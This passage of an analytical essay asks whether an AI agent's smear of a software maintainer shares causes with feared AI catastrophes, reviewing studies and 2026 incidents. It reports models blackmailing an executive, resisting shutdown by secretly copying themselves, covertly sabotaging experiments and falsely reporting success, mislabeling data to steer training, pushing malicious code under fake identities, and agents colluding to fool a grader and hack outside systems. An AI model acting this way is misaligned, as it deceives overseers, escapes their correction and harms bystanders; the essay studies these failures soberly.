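To the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity, she replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. This example shows how damage can spread, but not that it would be permanent. Connections also help with recovery, because an unaffected region can send food, equipment and expertise to one in trouble.

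The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025). He uses "polycrisis" to mean a set of crises that make one another worse. He argues that AI will cause several distinct harms, that their interaction will do much more damage than the harms would separately, and that the total could amount to an existential catastrophe. He assumes for the sake of argument that no one actor dominates the world, that change stays slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI pursues a goal without limit. His argument is therefore aimed at readers who find the usual takeover stories far-fetched.

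The second part matters most, and Bales gives four reasons for it. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest and weaken the state. Repeated emergencies could exhaust hospitals, agencies and the public. Wealthy people could buy protection from the damage and lose interest in fixing it. Disinformation could make it harder for people to agree on what is wrong. A society in that condition might let a few people take lasting control, gradually hand its decisions to AI systems, or fail to resist an AI takeover that it could otherwise have stopped.

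He claims only that this is plausible enough to investigate, and he deliberately leaves out most of what might go right. He mentions in a note that one harm can reduce another, as when a dramatic accident leads to careful regulation. The Grok scandal seems to be an example, since the EU's ban came into force within a year of it. But Fontana and colleagues cite research on three forums where people make such images, which found that a new American regulation had not suppressed the activity.

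A more modest version of the argument may be the easiest to defend. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) proposes that today's AI harms could magnify other existential risks without being existential themselves. For example, a country whose citizens distrust official announcements would handle a pandemic badly, whether or not AI helped cause it.

### From harassment to weaker institutions

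Harassment of individuals plays little part in either Kasirzadeh's account or Bales's. To connect it with their arguments, we need a chain of events in which, roughly, abuse becomes easy to produce, more people suffer it, some of them leave public roles, the institutions they leave get worse, and those institutions then fail in a crisis.

The evidence for the first step is strong. Grok's output rose about fourteenfold between one nine-day period and the next, and its users needed no skill or special software. The second step is well supported for sexual images, since even one of the largest forums for fake pornography had only 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. For harassment by agents, the evidence is a single famous case, and there is no count of how often such harassment happens.

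Some evidence supports the third step. MIDAS links sustained harassment to withdrawal from public life, and reports that journalists, activists and researchers, especially women, often censor themselves or leave platforms. But leaving a platform is a much smaller withdrawal than leaving a job. People who are already anxious or thinking of quitting may also be more likely to report harassment, which would make the link look stronger than it is. And abuse sometimes has the opposite effect. A student MIDAS calls Maya stopped going to campus events after someone circulated a real intimate photo of her, but she now campaigns for better policies. Shambaugh responded by writing four long posts and giving interviews.

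The rest of the chain is mostly conjecture. Whether an institution suffers when people leave depends on who they are and how easily it can replace them. A national parliament will always find candidates, although it may find fewer women or fewer people with young children. A volunteer software project with a handful of maintainers could lose most of its knowledge if two of them quit. Showing whether AI-made abuse is having this effect would require a study of resignations, ideally one that followed officials or maintainers over several years and compared people targeted by strangers with similar colleagues who were not.

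Bales's argument supports the last step in general, because an institution with fewer capable people has less capacity to spare in an emergency. But nobody knows how much of the damage would come from harassment rather than from unemployment, disinformation or ordinary bad management, and the answer greatly affects the estimate of harm. If a wave of abuse like Grok's raised the chance of human extinction by one in a million, it would add 8,000 expected deaths, more than five times the highest figure for its direct harm in the calculation above. If it raised the chance by one in a billion, it would add eight. Nobody has data that could show which figure is closer to the truth, so for now the case for taking automated abuse seriously is much stronger when it rests on the harm to people like Roper and Smith than on the risk of civilization collapsing.

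## Whether the harassment and the feared catastrophes come from the same failure

The argument that a stronger agent would do the same thing on a larger scale depends on why MJ Rathbun attacked Shambaugh. If the operator secretly ordered the attack, that order mostly explains it. If nobody ordered it, at least three explanations fit the public record, and they lead to different expectations about more capable systems.

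### Goal, role or mistake

The agent may have been pursuing its goal of getting code accepted, and attacked Shambaugh's reputation to make him stop blocking it. Researchers who fear an AI takeover mostly worry about this kind of failure. A system that pressures people because pressure works should get better at applying it, and at hiding it, as the system becomes more capable.

Or the agent may have been playing the role described in its personality file. An indignant essay is a likely continuation of a story about a proud programmer whose code is rejected, whether or not it helps get the code merged. A stronger model would play its character more convincingly, which could make it gentler or nastier depending on the character.

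A third possibility is that the agent got the facts wrong and then did what many people think is right when someone abuses a position of power, which is to call them out publicly. MJ Rathbun took the rejection of its code as prejudice, but Shambaugh had set the task aside for a newcomer. A better model would presumably make fewer false accusations, though it might also make more true ones about people nobody had asked it to expose.

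The explanations can overlap, since a character can have goals and a goal can rest on a false belief. Rerunning the agent and changing one thing at a time could help separate them. If the agent was pursuing a goal, the attacks should become rarer when it knows that the maintainers never reverse a decision. If it was playing a role, replacing its personality file with a mild one should stop them. If it was mistaken, fully explaining why the issue was closed to agents should stop them. Nobody seems to have published this experiment, so most of the evidence comes from other agents.

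### The blackmail experiments of 2025

Shambaugh compared his own case with tests from *Agentic Misalignment*, which Aengus Lynch and colleagues published with Anthropic in June 2025. The tests put a model in charge of email at a fictional company and, in the main version, gave it the goal of promoting American competitiveness. The emails showed that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. that day.

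Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models from several companies. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail Johnson in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Companies have since replaced all of these models, so the rates don't describe current ones, but the experiment's design still helps to separate the explanations.

The evidence from the blackmail experiment mostly supports the explanation that the models were pursuing a goal. The instructions didn't describe a combative character, and some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical before choosing it as the most effective option. No model blackmailed anyone in a control version where it faced neither a shutdown nor a conflict between its goal and the company's. A factual mistake doesn't explain much, because the models had understood the situation correctly.

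Lynch and colleagues concede that they deliberately closed off other options, so that the model had to choose between failing and doing harm. They also placed the affair and the shutdown close together, which may have hinted that the model was meant to use one against the other. The role explanation therefore remains possible, since a secret affair and a five o'clock deadline are a familiar setup for blackmail in thrillers. One result counts against it. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Johnson in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was a test. A model that was only completing a story should have blackmailed him more often in the runs where it stated that it was a test. But a model may also behave better when it suspects a test because it expects to be graded.

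MJ Rathbun, by contrast, had several harmless options and faced no deadline or shutdown. The blackmail experiments did not test whether a model would attack someone under those conditions.

### Models of 2026

Newer models blackmail much less often in the original test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic has reported substantial progress on it. Some of that progress may come from models recognizing the test. When researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representation of being evaluated, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. That is still far below the earlier rate of 96%, so training has probably changed more than the model's ability to spot a test.

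For the 2026 study, Lynch and colleagues wrote new scenarios set in fictional workplaces and searched for situations in which 14 recent models would go wrong. An AI auditor played the people in each scenario. The researchers kept adjusting the scenarios until something interesting happened, and usually ran each model only 20 times, so the results show that a behavior can recur, but not how common it is in ordinary use or which company's models are safest.

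Lynch and colleagues describe the attack on Shambaugh as an attempt "to coerce him into reversing the decision", which assumes the goal explanation is correct. They also built a scenario inspired by the case, but with a shutdown instead of a rejection. They instructed Google's Gemini, playing an OpenClaw agent, to comply gracefully if its operator shut it down. When the operator began the shutdown, Gemini copied its memory files to a public blog and asked readers to make further copies. When told to remove the backup, it took down the visible request and secretly made another backup. It wrote, "I'm an autonomous agent, and I will be proactive about my own continuity."

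Deceiving an operator to survive is close to what people who fear an AI takeover expect. However, the sentence is also what an AI in a film would say, and the study reports no rate for this scenario. It doesn't show whether Gemini would have attacked a maintainer.

A different scenario gives clearer evidence of planning. Gemini 3.1 Pro, working as a research agent, objected to an experiment that it thought would remove another model's ability to withdraw consent. It reasoned that canceling the job would alert the team, who would probably restart it, so it secretly replaced a file to make the experiment do nothing and reported success. It covertly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. Of the 11 other models tested, Kimi K2.6 did so once and the other ten never did in 200 runs. Several of those ten interfered without permission but told the team. Choosing concealment because open resistance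 would fail looks like pursuit of a goal, but evidently not every capable model of mid-2026 did this.

The best-controlled experiment in the study involved no threats at all. Lynch and colleagues asked models to read records in which another AI had refused an operator's instruction, and to label each record as compliant or non-compliant. The correct answer was always "non-compliant". They then varied one sentence, which described what would happen to the labels:

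| Model | Wrong when the correct label would train future models not to refuse | Wrong when the consequence was reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 3.3% |

The records were the same in both conditions, so the stated consequence must have changed the answers. In some of their reasoning, the models openly gave it as their reason, arguing that an honest label would teach future models to obey harmful requests. Models from other companies gave far fewer wrong labels (11.1% for GPT-5.5 and 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro), although the researchers had picked records on topics that Claude models tend to care about. Under a stricter definition of compliance, Mythos Preview's error rate fell to 6.7%, mainly because the model then usually declined to give a label.

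This result combines two of the explanations. The Claude models acted to bring about an outcome, which fits the goal explanation, but they treated that outcome as morally right. They also knew the facts. A model can therefore mislead the people it works for out of something like conscience, and correcting its factual beliefs would not stop it.

The study's fraud scenario supports the same conclusion. A founder used GPT-5.5 to close down his company and hide a $35,000 payment to himself. In some runs the model helped him. In one, it detected the fraud, passed information from his private files to a lawyer, and warned his investors after he had told it to stop. Unlike MJ Rathbun, which was wrong about Shambaugh, GPT-5.5 was right about the fraud, but it still exposed the founder without permission. Lynch and colleagues think it should have refused to help any further and done nothing else,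 because a model that acts on its suspicions will sometimes be wrong.

### Agents of Chaos

These experiments used invented workplaces, but in February 2026, while MJ Rathbun was publishing its attack, researchers were testing real OpenClaw agents in a laboratory. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes how twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break these agents, which had email accounts, a shared chat server and nearly unlimited control of their own virtual machines. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5, an open model.

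Among other failures, the agents gave strangers private emails, started background programs that would never end, and reported finishing jobs they hadn't finished. Shapira asked an agent called Ash to keep a secret and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email. When she kept pushing, it proposed a "nuclear" option, asked her to confirm, and wiped its own email setup, which belonged to its owner. The secret was still on the email provider's server. Ash later posted online that the episode confirmed it would refuse harmful requests "even from authority figures".

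Shapira and colleagues compare this with research on human misconduct, which finds that people do harm more easily when they believe they have a moral reason. Comparing it with MJ Rathbun is reasonable, since MJ Rathbun also presented an overreaction as a stand on principle. But deleting something wasn't Ash's idea. A person asked for it, rejected milder solutions and approved the drastic one twice.

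The accusation in the case closest to defamation also came from a person. Shapira posed as Ash's owner and told the agent that someone named Haman Harasha was trying to harm the owner and all Jews. She told Ash to warn everyone it could. Ash emailed its whole contact list and tried to post the accusation on Moltbook. The name means "Haman the wicked", after the villain of the Book of Esther, so a more careful agent might have been suspicious. Ash acted on a false belief, which fits the mistake explanation, but it was also following what it believed were its owner's orders.

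People started most of what the agents did during the study. The agents could set their own reminders and work unsupervised, but they rarely did, and they usually asked for detailed instructions even when their owners had told them to be autonomous. A software fault that blocked scheduled tasks until 10 February explains some of this. Even so, the agents' reliance on people makes MJ Rathbun's 59 hours of activity look unusual for an OpenClaw agent of the time. The difference may be due to its operator having told it to schedule its own work. It is also slight evidence that somebody was steering it.

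In one small case, the agents did judge a person without being asked to. Shapira had made the same request for a file to two agents, Doug and Mira. Doug refused and Mira complied. When their owner reminded them to check their email, they compared notes, and Doug warned Mira that Shapira was running "the same pattern on both of us". Doug was right, since Shapira was testing them. Doug had no public blog to publish on, and the warning stayed on the lab's own chat server.

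### Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

The closest parallel to the attack on Shambaugh came in July 2026, when an AI agent again pressured the maintainer of a real open-source project. This time a government laboratory had the agent's full records.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. AISI had given the agents open internet access and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, so these rates do not describe ordinary use.

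In the most serious run, Mythos 5 first tried and failed to solve the challenge by permitted means. It then concluded, without properly checking, that a real software project supplied the system it was trying to enter. It submitted malicious code to the project, researched the maintainers, and used fake identities to press one of them to accept the code. An outsider pointed out that the code was malicious. The agent called the problem an "honest mistake", pretended to fix the code, and tried to put the malicious part back, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). It stopped only when it reached the limit on how much text it could process. The project never accepted the code, and AISI found no real-world harm.

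Nobody had told Mythos 5 to deceive anyone. AISI concluded that the deception was a by-product of the agent's attempt to complete its task. The details support this, because every step served that task and the agent showed no sign of a grievance. It needed the maintainer's approval, so it was reassuring, whereas MJ Rathbun was insulting. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

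In some runs, AISI's instructions accidentally put the intended solution off limits, which pushed the agents towards breaking the rules. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 attacked the forbidden route in seven of the ten runs with these faulty instructions. These runs resemble the blackmail experiments, in which every harmless option led to failure. But AISI also saw agents go out of bounds in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly, so the faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation.

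The role explanation is hard to dismiss. Perhaps the agent was playing a hacker and treated everybody it met as part of the exercise. AISI had asked Mythos 5 to act as an attacker and had not told it to leave outsiders alone, and the internet is full of accounts of hackers tricking people into letting them in. In August, AISI couldn't say how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario.

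### Replaying the incident

AISI tried to find out by rerunning the scenario with simulated people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. If that belief had caused the attacks, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person should have reduced them. AISI (2026) reports in its summary of the work that doing so did not lower the attack rate.

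This is the most direct test so far of the mistake explanation, and the results went against it. The people in the replay really were simulated, so a model that recognized the simulation would have been right to ignore what AISI told it. But Järviniemi and colleagues also questioned Mythos 5 directly, and it frequently attacked in situations where it told them that attacking would harm real people. That makes honest confusion less plausible. The agent's remarks about simulation look more like excuses than reasons, although nobody can be sure what a model believes from what it writes.

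Recognizing the harm may still make some difference. According to XenoSpectrum, attacks were less common when a model recognized the harm early, but a model that had started an attack almost never stopped. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that telling the model about the harm made no difference. A model that raises the harm unprompted may already be more cautious, but it can disregard a fact given in its instructions.

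*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* describes a broader test of 100 simulated scenarios, each with a cybersecurity challenge and an opportunity to attack outsiders who had nothing to do with it. Mythos 5 was an especially bad case, but Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in models from other companies.

Newer Claude models attacked much less often. Anthropic suggests that better training may be partly responsible. AISI can't rule out that the models were being careful because they recognized a test, and the newer models more often said they were being tested. The blackmail result for Sonnet 4.5 shows that test awareness can hide some bad behavior, but also suggests that the hidden part can be small. Measuring the newer models with that awareness suppressed would help settle the disagreement.

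Newer models from other companies have not always improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. If these attacks were simply errors of understanding, a more capable model should have carried out fewer. The two companies' results together suggest that the tendency depends on how a developer trains a model and doesn't automatically change with ability.

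### Different motives and a missing restraint

The goal explanation fits Mythos 5 best, although the role AISI had given it also helps explain its behavior. For MJ Rathbun, the role explanation seems most likely, combined with a mistake about why Shambaugh had closed the proposal. A 1,100-word essay about Shambaugh's insecurities was a poor way to persuade him to accept a three-line change to plotting code, but it fits the "programming God" described in the agent's personality file. The agent's plan to build a case for "AI contributor rights" also had little to do with getting the code merged.

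MJ Rathbun's same-day apology is weaker evidence that it had no settled plan than it seems, because an agent can also apologize as a tactic. Mythos 5 admitted to an "honest mistake" while it was trying to restore the malicious code. In one of the sabotage runs that Lynch and colleagues describe, Gemini decided to confess because a scandal about a rogue agent would stop the experiment it opposed. MJ Rathbun differs in that it did not resume its campaign after apologizing, though it left the attack online.

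If this is right, the two best-known cases of an AI agent pressuring a software maintainer had different causes. The July case, involving Mythos 5, is then much better evidence about the takeover that researchers fear than the February case, because Mythos 5 kept pursuing one aim, concealed what it was doing and adapted when people resisted.

The cases do share a lack of restraint. The goal, the role and the mistake are all accounts of what pushed the agent towards hurting someone, but none of them explains why nothing stopped it. Decent people also have goals, tempers and false beliefs, but they mostly don't smear or defraud strangers, because they have a fairly firm reluctance to do so and don't need to reason their way to it each time. MJ Rathbun's file contained a rule against being an "asshole", and Mythos 5 could say that an attack would harm real people, yet both agents acted against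 these considerations. A takeover by AI systems would require the same lack of restraint, whatever set it off.

Whether the February attack and the feared catastrophes are the same failure depends partly on where we look for the cause. The motives were probably different, but both seem to involve a similar lack of restraint. That similarity is real but limited, because a model could lack restraint about insulting a volunteer, which its training may have treated as a minor matter of tone, and still reliably refuse to help kill anyone.

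### How acting out a role could be dangerous

As Theahura pointed out, a model that is only playing a villain can still take real money, so the role explanation is little reassurance. To play a schemer convincingly over hundreds of steps, a model would also have to make plans, keep its lies consistent and hide evidence. A model that did all that would be carrying out a scheme, and it would make little difference to anyone affected whether the model had the goal itself or was playing a character who did.

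An agent's role can also outlast a single conversation, because the model receives its personality file again at every turn. Anyone who can edit that file may be able to change how the agent behaves.

One of the researchers in *Agents of Chaos* did this to Ash. He persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to store a link to the document in its memory. He could still edit the document, and later added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in particular ways. On one of them, Ash was supposed to get other agents to shut down. It refused about half the time, but the researcher reworded the instruction after each refusal until it complied. Ash sent manipulative messages to another agent and, when the researcher added a list of banned members, removed people from the server. It also shared the constitution with another agent without anyone suggesting it. That agent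 might then have taken on the same role without the researcher ever contacting it.

Even if nobody writes a sinister role for a model, it can pick one up from its training text, which includes many stories about AI systems that deceive their makers and resist being switched off. A model told only that it is an autonomous AI agent may draw on those stories to work out how such an agent behaves. The Gemini agent that secretly backed itself up may have done this, but we can't tell from the experiment.

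A role seems less likely than a stable goal to sustain the long effort a takeover would probably require. A character that depends on a text file could disappear when somebody changes the file. Mythos 5 shows that an agent can stay deceptive throughout a long run, but it was working on one challenge, and there is no evidence that it carried the aim into anything else.

The remedies also differ. If a bad role caused the conduct, the operator can write a better file, and the developer can train the model to keep some limits whatever character it is playing. A rewritten file would do much less to change a goal that the model holds across characters. It might also make the problem harder to detect, because a system that understood why its owner had changed the file could behave well while it thought someone was checking.

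## Whether the harm grows as agents gain ability and numbers

Circumstances kept the damage small when MJ Rathbun attacked Shambaugh. People who expect the harm to grow are predicting that those circumstances won't last. Several incidents since February have involved more capable agents, or far more of them, and give some idea of which limits hold, though none was harassment in the ordinary sense.

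### What limited the harm in February

One agent attacked one person, Shambaugh. It could do little except publish text about him, and it found no affair, debt or illness to use against him. He was also unusually calm and well prepared.

Most of this had little to do with the agent's ability. An equally capable agent could have done more harm if its target had a secret or was already close to despair. More access would have made the same model more dangerous. A better model would mainly do the work better, posting the right link the first time, inventing fewer details and finding more true ones.

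Numbers matter because Shambaugh's defence depended on there being only one post, which he could read and draft an answer to within a day. If there had been several hundred, he couldn't have answered them all that quickly, and anyone who searched for his name would have found little else.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account of what happened between 7 and 13 July. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

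On 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. The company intended each agent to work alone. Some tasks were impossible because of faults in the test, and agents with those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They noticed other agents running at the same time and set up a message board. Roughly 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

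The agents believed that an automated grader would check how they had reached their answers. Most of those who joined the attack apparently wanted to learn how the grader worked so that they could fool it, a motive unrelated to Hugging Face. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task but took part anyway.

Wijk and colleagues found that the large group of agents reached milestones that its members couldn't have reached alone, so the damage an agent can do depends partly on how many others it can work with. One agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments on the board during its active periods, and in a random sample of 30 agents, nine had taken on work that traced back to it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

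It is less clear how much damage the agents did. According to a short summary by Greenblatt (2026), hundreds of agents obtained data from Hugging Face and tried to get deeper access, but the investigators were not asked to establish how far the compromise went. Agents also compromised OpenAI's own systems, and that compromise continued after 13 July. Amodei, who runs a rival company, described the economic damage as minimal.

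As Fortune (2026) pointed out, OpenAI set the terms of the review, which left out the compromise of its own systems. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, so their counts are approximate. They couldn't explain why so many of the attacking agents stopped at once early on 12 July, after which the attack wound down. Their account therefore provides little evidence that anyone ended the attack on purpose.

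Most of the activity came from an unreleased model that OpenAI calls "highly persistent", while GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5%. Greater persistence may make a model more dangerous, or OpenAI may have launched many more agents with that model. The investigators' account isn't enough to tell which.

Two of the limits seen in February clearly no longer applied. The agents took data instead of only writing about their target, and there were hundreds of them. But they weren't trying to harm or discredit anyone, and Greenblatt writes that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The incident shows that a large group of agents can do serious hacking that nobody asked for, but not whether such a group would try to harm a person.

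### The attack on RubyGems

Two months earlier, on 11 and 12 May, more than 2,000 junk packages arrived on RubyGems, which hosts free add-ons for the programming language Ruby. The maintainers stopped new users from signing up for four days. SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations* reported at the time that the target seemed to be RubyGems itself and not its users. Security companies were puzzled about the purpose because many of the packages only fetched documents that British local councils had already published.

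Three outside investigators, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), argue in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed cyber-attack on RubyGems* that OpenAI's agents uploaded the packages while doing ordinary web research. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, and the agents behaved much like the ones that had used an old German wiki as a message board. The security news site The Hacker News adds, in *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026), that agents that returned to RubyGems in June fetched 49 of the same files as the wiki agents.

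Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, considers the resemblance to the wiki agents the most convincing evidence, because OpenAI has confirmed that those agents were its own. That seems right, because although anybody can put "oai" in a file name, an impostor would also have had to imitate agents that nobody publicly linked to OpenAI until September.

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI replied that the tasks were benign. A day later, Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* that the company was looking into the claim. OpenAI's reply doesn't contradict the investigators, who also think somebody had only asked the agents to look things up.

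Kitts and colleagues found that, besides sending junk, the agents ran their own code on the servers of a related documentation site and tried to steal RubyGems users' access keys. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the theft succeeded or why the agents attempted it, because the investigators could see only the packages, not the agents' reasoning.

If the attribution is correct, much of the known harm came from volume. A maintainer can delete one unwanted package in seconds, but 2,000 of them closed the service to newcomers for most of a week. The burden again fell on people who maintain free software. Four months passed before anyone publicly named a likely source, whereas Shambaugh could immediately look up the account that MJ Rathbun used to attack him.

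### A false tip in Philadelphia

Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's less capable models, caused a much smaller incident on 18 July. Anthropic had told it to think up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in a form there, indicating that it might have information about a killing.

The tip never reached a detective. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found it in the site's records, labelled as spam, after Anthropic called them about it. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates the call to 7 October, 81 days after the model sent the tip.

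Haiku 4.5's false tip to the police did no damage because it ended up in spam, not because the model's ability was limited. Sending a false lead takes no more skill than filling in a form. If the tip had named someone and reached an investigator, an innocent person might have been suspected of murder, which would be worse than what happened to Shambaugh. The police reminded technology companies that these cases "involve real victims, grieving families".

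Greater ability could have made this harm either larger or less likely. A more capable model might have written a tip that passed for a real one, or it might have ruled out a murder inquiry as unsuitable for an exercise and chosen another page.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

At Hugging Face, the agents that attacked had been reading each other's messages. Misconduct may therefore become more common when agents work together, even if each model stays the same. Sumer Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, tested this with a mild form of misconduct.

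Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on six commercial models. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail it. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task properly. An agent counted as cheating if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test.

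When Vaid tested agents alone, only 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that listed teammates' earlier code and labelled each piece as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheat did not reliably stop agents from using it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record still used it. The cheat had shown them something that worked on the test. Vaid also found that agents copied the same code much more often when the record called it accepted.

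To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the previous round's code from six neighbours, this time without labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the first problem, 11% of agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% cheated three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%.

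Team size alone had almost no effect on cheating. With an empty record, 2 of 159 agents in teams of 256 cheated, and none of the 155 in teams of seven did. Adding agents seems to raise the rate of cheating only when they can see each other's cheats. The cheating also did not carry over to the networks' second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

These results fit the Hugging Face attack quite well, since those agents also had impossible tasks and could read about each other's cheating. The results don't show that harassment would spread the same way. Every task was a programming problem, and nobody was hurt when an agent cheated. Cheating also got agents a passing result, which honest work couldn't, while an agent that copies a personal attack may gain nothing. A model may treat a rule about test answers as less important than a rule against harming people.

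Results also varied by model. About 80% of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in all of them. Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of companies may depend on the setting.

MJ Rathbun's public log advised "Fight back", and other agents could have read it. Researchers could test whether harassment spreads this way with a version of Vaid's experiment in which they put such a log in the shared record, have a maintainer reject an agent's work, and count how many agents attack the maintainer. Until someone runs that test, the idea that harassment spreads from agent to agent remains a guess.

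### Rate, ability and numbers

The total harm from misconduct depends on how many agents there are, how often each one misbehaves and how much damage each incident causes. The evidence differs for each quantity, and it is much better for hacking and cheating than for harassment.

| Quantity | Hacking and cheating | Harassment of people |
|---|---|---|
| How often agents misbehave | Down in some newer models, up in others | No measurement |
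| How much each agent can do | Up | No measurement; older models could already write an attack |
| How many agents there are | Up, though nobody has a full count | Up, for the same agents |

The rate is the hardest to estimate because it depends so much on what the agents are doing. In AISI's July tests, agents took unsanctioned action in about 8% of runs. Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 runs by the end of July, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that a wider search found only four incidents in which a model reached the open internet and attacked or endangered real systems, or about one per 120 million transcripts.

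Neither figure is a general rate of misconduct. AISI's comes from deliberately permissive hacking tests, and Anthropic's total presumably includes many transcripts in which the model had no chance to attack anybody. Anthropic's four incidents all came from tests built by the same outside partner, where a misconfiguration connected models to the internet although they had been told they were in a simulation. The number of opportunities for harm would be a better denominator, but nobody has published that number.

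Training seems to reduce some kinds of misconduct. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports a failure rate of 0.8% for that model on one test, down from 25% for the older Claude Opus 4.5. On a harder test, in which researchers wrote the start of the model's response, Mythos Preview still took destructive actions 18% to 25% of the time, about half the rate of Opus 4.6.

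A lower rate doesn't guarantee less harm. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it did not believe the model had "dangerous coherent goals", but had seen it take misaligned actions to complete tasks. A few months later, Mythos 5 tried to deceive a software maintainer to complete a task. AISI's later tests found attacks becoming rarer in newer Claude models but more common in GPT-6 Astra, so there is no single trend in the rate to project into next year.

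Ability has risen more consistently. The July agents got past a barrier where OpenAI's earlier models had given up. But writing was never the difficult part of harassment. Better models could make an attack more effective by linking somebody's anonymous accounts, finding a secret or sounding like a friend, but no one has measured how much more this harms victims.

The number of agents is also growing, and one company can launch tens of thousands in a single experiment. Treating these agents as independent is risky because many run on the same model and share its weaknesses, so one trigger can set off a large number at once. If they then cooperate, they can do things that none could do alone. California's definition of catastrophe requires a single incident. One attack by a thousand agents would plainly meet that requirement, while a thousand scattered attacks might not, even if the amount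 of misconduct were the same.

### Reasons to doubt a rising curve

None of the known incidents killed anyone, and all of them ended. RubyGems reopened after four days, and Philadelphia's police never acted on the tip. Hundreds of agents cooperated for days at Hugging Face without causing any known injury, which is evidence against the idea that suffering always grows in proportion to agents' ability or numbers.

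Companies can also learn from these failures. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new system that watches for models trying to escape a test or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The system blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A search of recent internal tests found models using misconfigurations, but none of those cases compromised an outside system. If other developers take similar steps, the chance of another incident like the one at Hugging Face could fall even as models become more capable.

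This is a good reason to expect fewer accidents inside well-run laboratories, but it is less reassuring about agents like MJ Rathbun, whose owners may run them at home without monitoring. Containment has also been less successful than it looks. Agents came back to RubyGems in June and uploaded 83 more packages, and the attack on Hugging Face may have stopped only because the agents' runs ended.

The more basic objection is that nobody has measured harassment growing from damaged reputations to mass death as agents improve, and there is reason to doubt that it would. There are usually limits to how many people harassment reaches, how long it lasts and how hard it is to undo. A cleverer smear can make somebody lose a job or a marriage, and at worst it can contribute to a suicide. Greater ability can't make things worse than that for the victim. To kill thousands of people this way, agents would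 have to drive each of them to suicide.

The harm from hacking a single target has no comparable limit, because one hospital network or payment system serves many people. The summer's incidents are therefore a reason to worry more about capable agents with access to such systems. They give much less reason to think the harm Shambaugh suffered will grow into a catastrophe, even if many more people suffer it.

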